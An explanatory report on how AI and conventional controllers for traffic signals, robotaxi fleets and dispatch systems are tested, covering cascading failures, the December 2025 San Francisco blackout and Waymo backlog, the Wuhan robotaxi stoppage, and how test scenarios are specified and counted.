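# Scenario Simulation and Stress Testing of AI in Traffic Management and Other Critical Infrastructure

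## Automated controllers and how they are tested before release

Software now makes many routine decisions in transport and delivery, such as which traffic signal turns green, which driverless taxi collects a passenger and which van carries a parcel. Such a program is called a controller. It uses sensor data to decide what a piece of infrastructure does next. Some controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote. Others acquired their behaviour through machine learning, so nobody can simply read their rules in the code.

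Roads and depots form networks, so a problem at one point can spread. In a cascading failure, the loss or overload of one part causes further parts to fail in turn. Engineers look for such failures with simulations and with stress tests, which expose a system to conditions harsher than normal operation to find where and how it fails. Knowing what ordinary testing already does helps explain why those methods are needed. The signal-controlled junction is a good example because traffic engineers have documented its testing procedure in detail.

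### How a junction works

Traffic signals use phases to divide time at a junction among streams of traffic that cross one another. The glossary of the US National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) defines a phase as a timing unit for one or more movements, such as a left turn from the north or pedestrians crossing the main road. Each phase has a green period, then a yellow, then usually a short red in every direction while the last vehicles clear. A complete sequence of phases is a cycle. Detectors, often wire loops under the pavement or cameras above it, register waiting and passing vehicles.

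A lane with 40 seconds of usable green in a 90-second cycle can serve 20 vehicles per green, or 800 an hour, because vehicles in a moving queue cross the stop line about two seconds apart. If 18 vehicles arrive per cycle, the queue clears every time, but if 22 arrive, the leftover queue grows by two each cycle and reaches 80 after an hour (40 cycles). The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* allows 25 feet per vehicle, so those 80 vehicles fill 2,000 feet of lane, about 600 metres. Spillback occurs when a queue grows until it blocks the junction upstream.

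Engineers judge a junction mostly by travel time, queue length and delay. Delay is the actual travel time minus the time the same trip would take on an empty road. A driver who needs 75 seconds for a stretch that takes 43 when empty has a delay of 32 seconds, and 800 such drivers together lose about seven hours. Averages of these measures can hide a side street where people wait five minutes. They also leave out how much road the queue occupies, which matters most for neighbouring junctions.

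### Four kinds of signal control

Under fixed-time control, signals do not respond to traffic. Engineers set the length and order of the phases in advance from past traffic counts, usually with separate plans for different times of day. FHWA points out that the method needs no detectors, so detector faults cannot disrupt it. However, the plans become outdated as traffic changes. Retiming often happens only every three to five years, at $3,000 to $5,000 per junction, according to Miovision (2026), a Canadian firm that sells retiming software and so has an interest in making the old way look slow.

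Actuated control adds detectors and a few timers. A phase that turns green runs for at least its minimum green, typically 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a fast main road in FHWA's guidance. After that, each vehicle that crosses the detector extends the green by the passage time, say three seconds. The phase ends when the gap between vehicles is longer than that, or when it reaches its maximum green, say 40 seconds, if someone is waiting on a conflicting approach. The maximum also limits the effect of a broken detector. If the main road's detector sticks on, its phase runs for the full 40 seconds whenever anyone waits on the side street, even if the main road is empty. This delays drivers on the side street but, in light traffic, has no other effect.

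Adaptive control changes the plan itself by adjusting the cycle length, the split (each phase's share of the cycle) and the offset (the lag between greens at neighbouring junctions, which lets a group of cars meet successive greens). According to the National Academies, the two most widely used systems are SCATS, from Sydney, and SCOOT, from Britain. Both date from around 1980. Earlier systems switched whole plans in response to traffic, so often that junctions could spend most of their time in transition. SCOOT makes frequent small changes instead. Neighbouring junctions in adaptive systems commonly share a cycle length, so a wrong reading at one can shift the timings of others.

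The fourth kind uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers choose the reward, and training produces the timing rule.

### Reinforcement learning at one junction

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, studied a single four-armed junction that exists only in simulation. In each direction, the main street has two through lanes and a left-turn lane, and the cross street has one through lane and a left-turn lane, for a total of ten lanes.

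The state is the information the controller has when it makes a decision. It consists of 18 numbers: the number of vehicles in each of the ten lanes and, for each of the eight phases, the number of seconds it has been green (zero if it is not green). The action is the choice of the next pair of compatible phases from eight possible pairs. Before each decision, the program removes any pair that the junction's rules forbid at that moment, for instance because a minimum green time has not ended, so the controller cannot choose a forbidden pair however badly it has learned.

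The reward adds up the delay of every vehicle on the approaches and puts a minus sign in front:

$$r = -\sum_{v} \frac{d_v}{d_{max}}$$

where $d_v$ is the delay of vehicle $v$ and $d_{max}$ is 300 seconds. Three vehicles with delays of 30, 60 and 90 seconds give a reward of −(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = −0.6. An empty junction scores zero, the best possible.

The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, here a neural network that gives each of the eight pairs a probability. During each episode, the controller picks phases in the simulator and delays accumulate. The training algorithm then raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. A cap limits how much the policy can change in one update. Later rewards count for less. At the discount of 0.99 per decision that Kwesiga and colleagues used, a reward 100 decisions away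 counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. RL training for signals commonly takes thousands of episodes.

The resulting controller beat well-tuned actuated control, with average delay 11 to 32 per cent lower across movements. This is a respectable result, since many RL studies compare their controllers only with fixed-time signals, which are easier to beat. But the reward does not account for the next junction, so a controller can improve its score by emptying its own approaches into a nearly full street, at least until that street blocks its exits.

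### Robotaxis and dispatchers

In a robotaxi fleet, each car drives itself with its own sensors and onboard software, while a central program assigns trips and positions idle cars. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, sells robotaxi rides in several American cities. When a car meets a situation that its software rates as uncertain, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, it sends a request to a remote-assistance centre, where a person looks at the camera feed and answers a question or suggests a path. The car still does the steering and braking. If no answer comes, it switches to a fallback mode, a simpler behaviour for times when normal control is unreliable. In practice, the car often stops. Every car in the fleet depends on the same pool of staff, which mattered in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

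A logistics dispatcher is software that assigns work, such as parcels to vans, orders to warehouse robots or crews to flights. It usually solves an optimisation problem, minimising distance or lateness within limits on working hours and capacity, and solves it again when an order arrives or a vehicle breaks down. Machine learning often supplies the inputs, such as forecasts of demand or travel time. Large carriers, retailers and airlines have used dispatch software for years. The queues in these systems consist of orders. A plan that is optimal for the expected conditions may leave little slack if conditions differ.

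### What is in use in 2026

Fixed-time, actuated and SCOOT- or SCATS-type controllers run traffic signals on real streets around the world, while reinforcement learning (RL) controllers exist almost entirely in simulators. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes RL signal control as "largely undeployed" in real cities. In March 2026 Kwesiga and colleagues still listed obstacles to field use. In June the engineer Raphael Stern, in the University of Minnesota's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, thought it was only a matter of time before such controllers ran real signals, which implies that they did not yet.

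Other forms of AI are in use on public roads. According to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), published on 4 June, a system with a large AI model was in live use at 19 junctions in the city's Haidian district. It can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and lengthens a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. At 13 of the junctions, average speed rose by about 21 per cent after the switch and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent. However, the newspaper compares the system with signals on fixed timing round the clock, and a before-and-after figure cannot separate the controller's effect from that of other changes in the district. On 17 October, People's Daily's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026) still described Beijing's AI signal control as a pilot.

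The business site Inc. Russia reports that the Tees Valley authority in north-east England runs a predictive system across 196 signal sites. The system uses a digital twin, a simulation of the road network updated with live data, to forecast congestion and adjust signals without an operator. The authority credits it with saving 5,000 hours of delay in 12 months at six congested junctions. This is a modest saving of about 2.3 hours per junction per day, shared among all the traffic.

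AI can also be used offline to draft signal timing plans. Miovision's product, announced in May 2026, does this with a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions), and engineers can check the plans before they are used on the street. This changes testing considerably, because engineers can inspect a finished plan as a table of numbers but can observe a live RL controller's behaviour only by running it. *DGLight* (2026), a research project from April, tries to make live control easier to understand by training a language model to control signals and explain its choices in text, though the explanations may not give the real causes of those choices.

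### The test sequence

The U.S. Department of Transportation's course *Applying Your Test Plan to the NTCIP 1202 ASC Standard* describes how a city can test a new actuated signal controller against the American communications standard for such devices. Testing starts from requirements, such as "support at least 32 timing patterns", and a table links each requirement to test cases so that none is missed. Some test cases check that the controller works as required, and others check that it rejects invalid requests, such as a command to activate an undefined pattern. According to the course, the handling of invalid requests causes problems surprisingly often because testers neglect to check it.

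Testers first check each feature alone, which is called unit testing, and combine features only after each has passed, which is called integration testing. A single feature may need more than one test. For example, the city's software sends a five-second yellow light to the controller as the number 50, in tenths of a second. One test confirms that the controller stores 5.0 seconds, and another times the lamp, because a controller can store 5.0 seconds but show yellow for only 4.5.

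Controllers are next tested in simulated traffic. A microscopic simulator such as SUMO, an open-source program, moves each vehicle separately, updating its speed and position based on the gap to the car ahead, its route and the signals. The tester supplies a street map, the traffic demand and a signal plan, and the simulator outputs travel time, delay and queue length. RL controllers are often trained and tested in the same simulator, sometimes on identical traffic. A simulator contains only what someone has put into it. SUMO has no built-in way to represent a crash or a blocked lane, so Nguyen and colleagues had to write one, which places special vehicles in chosen lanes at a chosen time.

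Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces the simulated controller with a real one. As the Texas Department of Transportation describes it, real signal hardware controls traffic inside a simulation program. The simulator sends artificial detector signals to the controller, which returns signal outputs that direct the simulated cars. One reason to test this way, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation's *HILS Instruction Manual*, is that simulators may lack the more advanced functions of real controllers. Using a real controller removes one part of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a controller's performance in the simulator and in the field. An Oregon Department of Transportation study ran 15 traffic models three times each to see how timing changes would improve a corridor. The Florida Department of Transportation connected six vendors' controllers to one rig at once to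 decide which event records future controllers must produce. Neither project was designed to find out how a network collapses.

Site acceptance testing, done after delivery, is lighter than earlier testing. For communications, it mostly confirms the software version and the connections, because the first unit has already been fully tested. Engineers then observe traffic on the street. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* recommends at least three days of observation, two of them weekdays, and a drive along the corridor if its signals are coordinated. It also warns that adjustments "can have a domino effect" on other junctions. However, FHWA notes that routine fixes at one junction are usually made without considering nearby ones.

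### The conflict monitor

*OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a primer from MARC, the Kansas City area's regional council, describes a safeguard that works whether or not the controller has passed its tests. Every signalled junction has a conflict monitor, a separate piece of hardware that checks the outputs to the lamps. If two conflicting movements receive green together, the monitor overrides the controller and puts the signals into flashing mode. Under the Texas rules, set out in TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, this means flashing red on every approach. Newer cabinets have a malfunction management unit, which also communicates with the controller, according to the U.S. Access Board.

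The monitor checks only the lamps, so it protects drivers equally well whether the signals are run by a neural network or a clockwork timer. This is a major advantage for AI control, because preventing the most obviously lethal error at a junction does not require anyone to understand the policy. But the U.S. Department of Transportation calls the monitor only a base level of safety, and badly chosen timings can still raise crash rates. The monitor also has no information about the next junction, so it cannot detect that a green is useless because the road beyond is full. When it detects a fault, it switches the signals to flashing red, which requires every driver to stop, so far fewer vehicles get through the junction.

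### What a pass means

A pass means one version of a controller, in one configuration, met fixed criteria on the inputs the testers chose. The result no longer applies if the software changes, which is why the U.S. Department of Transportation wants devices retested after any update. It also may not hold for other inputs. When Kwesiga and colleagues trained a controller on a single pattern of origins and destinations, it did well on similar patterns and worse on very different ones, although a controller with more varied training still outperformed actuated control.

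The criteria also leave gaps between junctions, so a network can fail even when every part has passed its test. For example, two junctions might be 200 metres apart with one lane between them, both on 90-second cycles. The downstream junction can discharge 16 vehicles per cycle and passed its test with 15 arriving. Someone then retimes the upstream junction, which now sends 18 per cycle and passes its own test easily because delay there has fallen. Two extra vehicles per cycle stay on the road between the junctions. That road holds about 26, so after 13 cycles, or just under 20 minutes, the queue reaches back into the upstream junction and starts to block the cross street as well. Both controllers have worked to specification and neither conflict monitor has tripped, but no requirement covered the road between them.

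## What a cascading failure is and how it spreads

When the road between two correctly working junctions fills up, a small cascading failure has already occurred. The upstream junction fails because the downstream one lets out too few cars. A part fails, in this sense, when it no longer does its job at the rate other parts need, even if nothing is broken.

### Cascades, common causes and congestion

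In a cascading failure, each failure causes the next, though people use the word "cascade" for almost any large breakdown. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail from one shared cause, without one failure causing the next. When two parts, A and B, have both failed, the failure cascaded from A to B if B would have survived had A kept working and everything else happened as it did. If B would have failed anyway, the two failures may have a shared cause.

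In a cascading failure, the failure of one part causes others to fail. For example, when a traffic signal goes dark, its queue can grow back into the next junction and stop traffic there too. A backup battery at the first signal would have kept the second junction moving. If a storm instead cuts the power to a district and forty signals go dark, that is a common-cause failure, and a battery at one signal would not have kept the other thirty-nine working. A test that switches off one part at a time can reveal the cascade but will miss the effect of the storm, which disables many parts at once.

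In ordinary congestion at the evening peak, a queue grows and drivers are delayed, but the junction still serves as many cars per hour as usual. This is neither a cascading failure nor a common-cause failure. The queue starts a cascade when it reduces what another part of the system can do. Real events often combine the two types of failure, with a common cause setting off several cascades at once.

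### Spillback from road to road

A two-lane road 150 metres long between two junctions holds 40 standing cars, 20 in each lane, at about 7.5 metres per car. If 900 cars an hour arrive and 600 leave through the downstream signal, the road gains five cars a minute and is full after eight minutes.

From then on, the upstream junction can send in only 600 cars an hour, however long its green lasts, because space opens up no faster than that. The other 300 cars an hour queue further back, where they would fill a road of the same size in another eight minutes. A worse problem arises when drivers enter the junction on green, find no space ahead and stop in the middle, blocking the cross street. Suppose 600 cars an hour arrive on the cross street and its green can serve 800. If stopped cars block it for a third of that green, it can serve only about 533, and a queue forms of drivers who were not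 heading for the original bottleneck.

When such queues form a closed ring around a block, no street can empty until the next one does, which is gridlock in the strict sense. A green light can't clear it because the cars at the front have nowhere to go. Recovery is slow even without a closed ring. If arrivals on the 150-metre road fall from 900 to 500 cars an hour, the queue shrinks by 100 cars an hour and takes 24 minutes to disappear, three times as long as it took to form.

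A controller can prevent some of this by shortening the upstream green light while the road ahead still has room, so that cars wait where they block nobody. To do this, it needs a measurement of traffic on the road ahead. The reinforcement-learning controller that Kwesiga and colleagues trained has no such measurement, so a full exit road affects its inputs only once the queue at its own signal has stopped moving.

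### Load that moves elsewhere

Spillback travels backwards from a blockage, but load can also move onto whatever people use instead of the failed part. Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai described a simple, widely used model of this in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002).

Their network consists of nodes joined by links, and something travels between every pair of nodes along the shortest path. The load of a node is the number of shortest paths that run through it. Each node has a capacity proportional to its load on a normal day:

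$$C_j = (1 + a)\,L_j$$

where $L_j$ is the initial load of node $j$ and $a$ is the spare margin, so that $a = 0.5$ means 50 per cent to spare. The modeller removes one node. Paths that ran through it switch to the next shortest route, which changes the loads elsewhere. Every node whose new load exceeds its capacity then drops out, the program recalculates the paths, and the process repeats until no remaining node is overloaded. The size of the largest piece of network that still hangs together measures the damage.

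Three bridges over a river illustrate the rule. Bridge A carries 1,000 cars an hour, B carries 800 and C carries 200. With $a = 0.5$, their capacities are 1,500, 1,200 and 300. If C closes, its 200 cars move to B, which then carries 1,000, still within its capacity. If A closes, its 1,000 cars move to B, which would have to carry 1,800 and drops out. All 2,000 cars then move to C, which also drops out, leaving no bridge in use. To survive the loss of A, bridge B would need a margin of 1.25, or room for 2.25 times its normal traffic, and nobody builds bridges that large for a rare closure.

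Motter and Lai found the same asymmetry in much larger networks. When a few nodes carry most of the load, a network usually survives the loss of a random node, because most nodes carry little. But losing a single busy node can bring down a large part of the network, so a stress test that removes nodes at random may miss this weakness.

The model exaggerates cascading failures on roads. Traffic slows on an overloaded bridge, but the bridge still carries cars, and some drivers stay at home. The model fits power grids better, because protective equipment disconnects overloaded lines, as happened to one line after another in the North American blackout of 2003. For traffic, the model is more useful for finding the parts whose loss would be dangerous than for forecasting the effects of a particular closure.

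### A shared resource with too many users

Parts of a system that are far apart can still fail one after another if they depend on the same limited resource, such as a port that serves many supply chains or a room of human operators. Robotaxis that ask human operators for help are an example. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

The staff of a remote-assistance centre can answer 240 requests an hour. On a normal day the cars send 192 an hour, so the staff are busy 80 per cent of the time, and a car that sends a request when they are all busy waits about a minute. Then conditions on the streets change and requests rise to 480 an hour. The staff still answer 240, so the backlog grows by 240 an hour and reaches 120 cars after half an hour. The newest of those cars will wait 30 minutes. A 2.5-fold rise in requests has made the wait about thirty times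 longer.

Every car has followed its rules and the staff have worked at full speed. The newest car is waiting only because 120 other cars sent requests first, so this is a cascade by the thought experiment above, and a test with one car and one operator would not reveal it.

Recovery again takes longer than the build-up. If requests fall back to 192 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 48 an hour and takes two and a half hours to clear. Some answers may also be useless, because a car stuck behind another stuck car cannot move even when it has permission. If a quarter of the answers go to such cars, the staff free only 180 cars an hour, and the backlog reaches 150 after half an hour.

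### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo's fleet ran into a problem of this kind when a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote assistant for confirmation and stand still until the answer comes. Three days after the outage, Waymo wrote in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also acknowledged "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting.

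Waymo's 30 January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, gives a more precise timeline (Waymo, 2026). Some signals were out by noon, and the cars handled them for several hours without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. the company began to call cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

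*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account. At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo blocked the ambulance on the way, and it arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. fire crews set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo blocked the street for another unit. Immobile Waymos also blocked the city's buses and trams in seven recorded incidents, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

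Groups of stopped cars made the problem worse. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven more closed a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site. Its article summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, which went through hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix.

The overload that stranded the cars also slowed the city's efforts to get them moved. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., according to SFMTA, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it apparently on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor ended up texting Waymo's chief executive about individual cars, including the one on Grant Avenue. At a hearing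 before city supervisors in March, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in assistance requests, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Suspending the service did not end the trouble quickly. SFMTA received most of its reports after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m. One reason is that Waymo let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations, as one of its managers explained at the hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The arithmetic of a backlog also predicts a slow recovery. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive told the mayor that all the locations he had reported were clear and had been since before 7.

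### How many cars stopped, and why

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. Most accounts give this figure as nearly 1,600 stops. SFCTA's summary of the hearing misreports it as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", though only 829 were in the area. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, 63 according to SFCTA, somebody had to fetch the car.

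The count is a poor measure of the harm, which it can overstate or understate. Waymo points out that it includes stops with other causes, such as a congested merge or a wait behind another stationary vehicle. It also treats a two-minute stop on a quiet street the same as the one that held up the ambulance. The city asked for the length and location of each stop, but Waymo treats those details as confidential. SFMTA's records show 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the agency thinks its staff were too busy to record many others.

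The outage would have disrupted traffic in San Francisco even without robotaxis. Emergency calls rose by about 40 per cent that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. The delayed ambulance is stronger evidence of the cars' effect than any total, because the obstacle that delayed it is on record.

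Accounts also differ on why the cars stopped. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stops to the failure of the 5G mobile network, which cut the cars off from their base. If so, many of the stops would have had a common cause, and a larger staff would not have helped. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith offers three possible explanations, all of which he labels as speculation. The cars might have lost communication, they might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests once these exceeded the staff's capacity.

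The backlog is the better-supported explanation for most of the stops. It fits the timing, since service was tolerable for hours and then suddenly slumped, and it explains why nearly all the cars eventually drove on. CBS News itself reports that Waymo told the hearing its system was "simply overwhelmed". But the evidence comes largely from Waymo, and the backlog cannot explain the earliest problems. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, a Waymo was already in the way. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately".

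Waymo told the hearing that about 70 people are available at a time to help its cars. The company then had more than 2,500 vehicles, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so each assistant covered roughly 36 vehicles if staffing in December was similar. That can be enough when few cars need help, but in a blackout the number of requests grows with the number of cars on the road and the number of dark signals each one meets. Waymo introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages, but the fleet later grew too large for it.

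There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the Waymo hotline and got no effective response. SFMTA says it took a text from the mayor that time too.

Waymo has since made changes to reduce the number of requests. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", product director Chinmay Jain said at the hearing, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). In the illustrative example, avoiding 60 per cent of the 480 requests would bring the load back to 192, which the staff can handle. Doubling the staff would meet the demand but leave no margin.

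The remedy applies only to blackouts, however. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymos in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Ordinary congestion became a small cascade wherever a car drained its battery in the queue and then became an obstacle.

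### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in the road across Wuhan. The event resembled the one in San Francisco, but it may have been a different kind of failure. The police said only that there had been a "system failure". Later press reports blamed a loss of communication between the cars and the company's cloud, the remote computers they depend on.

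If the press reports are right, the stoppage itself was a common-cause failure. No car stopped because another had, so keeping one connected would not have helped the other ninety-nine. If a queue then formed behind a stopped car and blocked the next junction, that would be a cascade in the traffic, not in the fleet. The loss of communication could also have resulted from a cascade, for instance if one server failed and its work overloaded the rest. The term "system failure" could describe any of these.

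Each explanation calls for a different test. To look for a common cause, testers would cut the connection to every car at once and see where the cars stop. To find an overload like the one in San Francisco, they would keep the cars connected and increase the number of requests until waiting times became too long. A company could pass either test and fail the other, since more operators would not have helped cars that could not reach them and a second mobile network would not have shortened Waymo's queue.

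### A safe stop for one car

In both cities the cars stopped, which is roughly what their designers intend when the driving software has low confidence or a car loses contact. This is usually sensible for a single car, because a stationary car cannot run anyone over and the worst likely result is a short delay for the people behind it. Engineers who assess one vehicle at a time will tend to approve of this behavior.

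The judgement changes when many cars stop for the same reason. In the illustrative example, cars make 192 requests an hour and wait about a minute each time, so about three are stopped at any moment across the city. After half an hour of the surge, 120 are stopped. Each car's fallback behaviour is the same as before, but the stopped cars now block buses, fire engines and one another.

Smith objects even when only one car stops. The engineering standard SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. He has argued for years that the term needs a minimum standard that excludes merely pausing in a live traffic lane, which a human driver would not do. He also noticed in pictures from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular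 cars first, which is hard for a company that treats each car as independent.

An alternative is to let cars carry on without asking a person, and Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, favours something close to that. He told CBS News that less human interference would make things safer, and that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection if regulators had not required one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues nearly the opposite in Cyprus Mail. She says people are there for the moments when the system does not respond as it should, and that regulators should require backup for them.

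Driving on without confirmation is also risky. A dark junction at night can have pedestrians in the road and human drivers who do not reliably take turns, and a mistake there can kill someone. The value of the confirmation depends on how often it prevents such a mistake. Suppose that cars request confirmation at 1,000 dark junctions in an evening. If the assistants catch one dangerous error in every 10,000 requests, dropping the check would let through a tenth of an error on average, which seems minor compared with an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. If they catch one in every 100, dropping it would let through ten errors that evening, and the traffic jam is the better choice. Waymo's filing on the blackout does not give the real rate.

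There are options between the two. A car can pull over before the junction and send its request from the kerb, or choose a route that avoids the dark signals. The operator can reduce the number of cars on the road as soon as requests start to rise. Waymo's solution, an instruction to all cars in the area, reduces the staff's workload but makes the cars all depend on the same instruction. If an operator marks the wrong district or marks the right one too late, the mistake affects every car there.

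## How test scenarios are described, chosen and counted

A stress test can reveal only the failures that occur in the scenarios it includes. Waymo's cars had coped with smaller power cuts, so a test with a few cars and a few dark signals would not have exposed the problem with the confirmation rule. Engineers who test self-driving cars have developed a precise vocabulary for describing scenarios, which also works for traffic signals.

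### From a sentence to a test

A scenario specifies a starting state and the sequence of events that testers expose a system to. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the car industry's standard definitions, in which a scene is a snapshot of the road, everything on it and how these things relate to one another. A scenario is the development from one scene to the next over time.

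*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail for describing scenarios, because safety experts discuss what could go wrong in words, but a simulator can only run on numbers. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, sometimes with probabilities. A concrete scenario sets every parameter to a single value.

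"A lane is blocked at rush hour" is a functional scenario. The table gives logical and concrete versions of it, with illustrative numbers, for the 150-metre, two-lane road in the spillback example.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the blockage | 10 to 140 m along the road | 140 m |
| Lanes blocked | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Start | 7:30 to 8:30 a.m. | 7:50 a.m. |
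| Duration | 5 to 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cars arriving per hour | 700 to 1,100 | 900 |

Suppose that this blockage lets 600 cars an hour past. As before, the road, which holds 40 cars, is full after eight minutes, and the queue blocks the upstream junction for the other twelve. But with 700 cars an hour the road takes 24 minutes to fill, and the blockage ends first. For a blockage at this spot, spillback occurs when

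$$(q - 600)\cdot\frac{T}{60} > 40$$

where $q$ is the number of cars arriving per hour and $T$ is the duration in minutes. A tester who ran only the case with 700 cars could truthfully report that the junction had passed a test with a lane blocked at rush hour, and the report would be badly misleading.

Neurohr and colleagues point out that the term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous. It can mean the starting conditions, with the simulator determining what follows, or a complete record of every vehicle's position at every moment. Tests of signal controllers require the first kind. The tester sets the arrivals and the blockage, and the test measures how the controller affects the queues. In a replay of a complete record, the vehicles would move as they did under the old signals, whatever the new controller did.

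Ranges also don't capture how parameters relate to one another. Menzel and colleagues allowed for conditions that link parameters, such as one car being slower than another. According to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners did not adopt these conditions, so the XML version of OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard for scenario files, left them out. This omission is a problem for anyone looking for cascades, which depend on such relations. Neurohr and colleagues therefore add a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which states a condition and lets a program find values that satisfy it. An example is "a van blocks the exit road of a junction while that road is already more than half full".

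### Where scenarios come from

Recorded incidents supply realistic values. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for instance, contains concrete scenarios drawn from recorded motorway traffic, for testing automated lane-keeping against a UN regulation. But records contain few rare events and no unprecedented ones. San Francisco's records from before December 2025 could not have included a blackout of that size involving more than 800 robotaxis.

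Expert hazard analysis can cover events that have never occurred. In the procedure Menzel and colleagues describe for cars, experts combine an operating situation with a malfunction and rate the resulting hazard by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and whether the people involved could still prevent it. The results depend on which hazards the experts think of, and experts from different fields describe the same hazard in different detail. The ratings work best for single vehicles and can miss the harm caused when many cars stop at once.

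In systematic combination, testers choose a few values from each parameter's range, typically including the extremes, and combine them. This produces cases that nobody would have thought of, but it varies only the parameters that testers have listed. It also produces many pointless cases, which is one reason engineers also use programs that search for damaging ones.

Most real tests mix these sources. Nguyen and colleagues, whose T-REX framework simulates traffic incidents, drew blockage durations from a distribution based on real incidents. In the networks modelled on real cities, they placed blockages at random but made busy roads more likely to be chosen. This is sensible because Motter and Lai found that losing a busy node does far more damage than losing a random one. T-REX keeps every blockage at least ten metres from the ends of a road to avoid bugs in the simulator, so it never simulates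 a crash in the middle of a junction, which could block several streams of traffic at once.

### Ten million cases or fifty

The number of concrete scenarios in a logical scenario depends on the number of parameters, the width of their ranges and the step size, as *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) notes. Ten parameters with five values each give $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625 cases. At one minute of computing per case, one computer would need more than 18 years to run them all. Halving the step size gives each parameter nine values instead of five and raises the total to about 3.5 billion.

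Testers need far fewer runs if they assume that most failures require only two conditions at once, such as heavy traffic and a long blockage. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each run sets all ten parameters and so covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair. Covering all of them takes at least 25 runs, and 50 are enough.

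Fifty runs are enough to test every pair of values for any two of the ten parameters. The first 25 runs follow a table with six columns, each with five possible values, in which any two columns contain every pair of values exactly once. Ten parameters don't fit in six columns, so some share a column and always change together. A second table of 25 runs groups them differently, so that no two parameters share a column in both tables. The 50 runs take less than an hour.

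### What coverage figures leave out

A tester who has made those 50 runs can claim 100 per cent coverage of pairs. But any three of the parameters have 125 possible combinations of values, and 50 runs can include at most 50 of them, or 40 per cent. The tests may well miss a network collapse that happens only when a blocked lane, a broken detector and a football crowd coincide. Choosing runs at random does not solve the problem, because even 100 random runs have a 45 per cent chance of missing any particular combination of three values.

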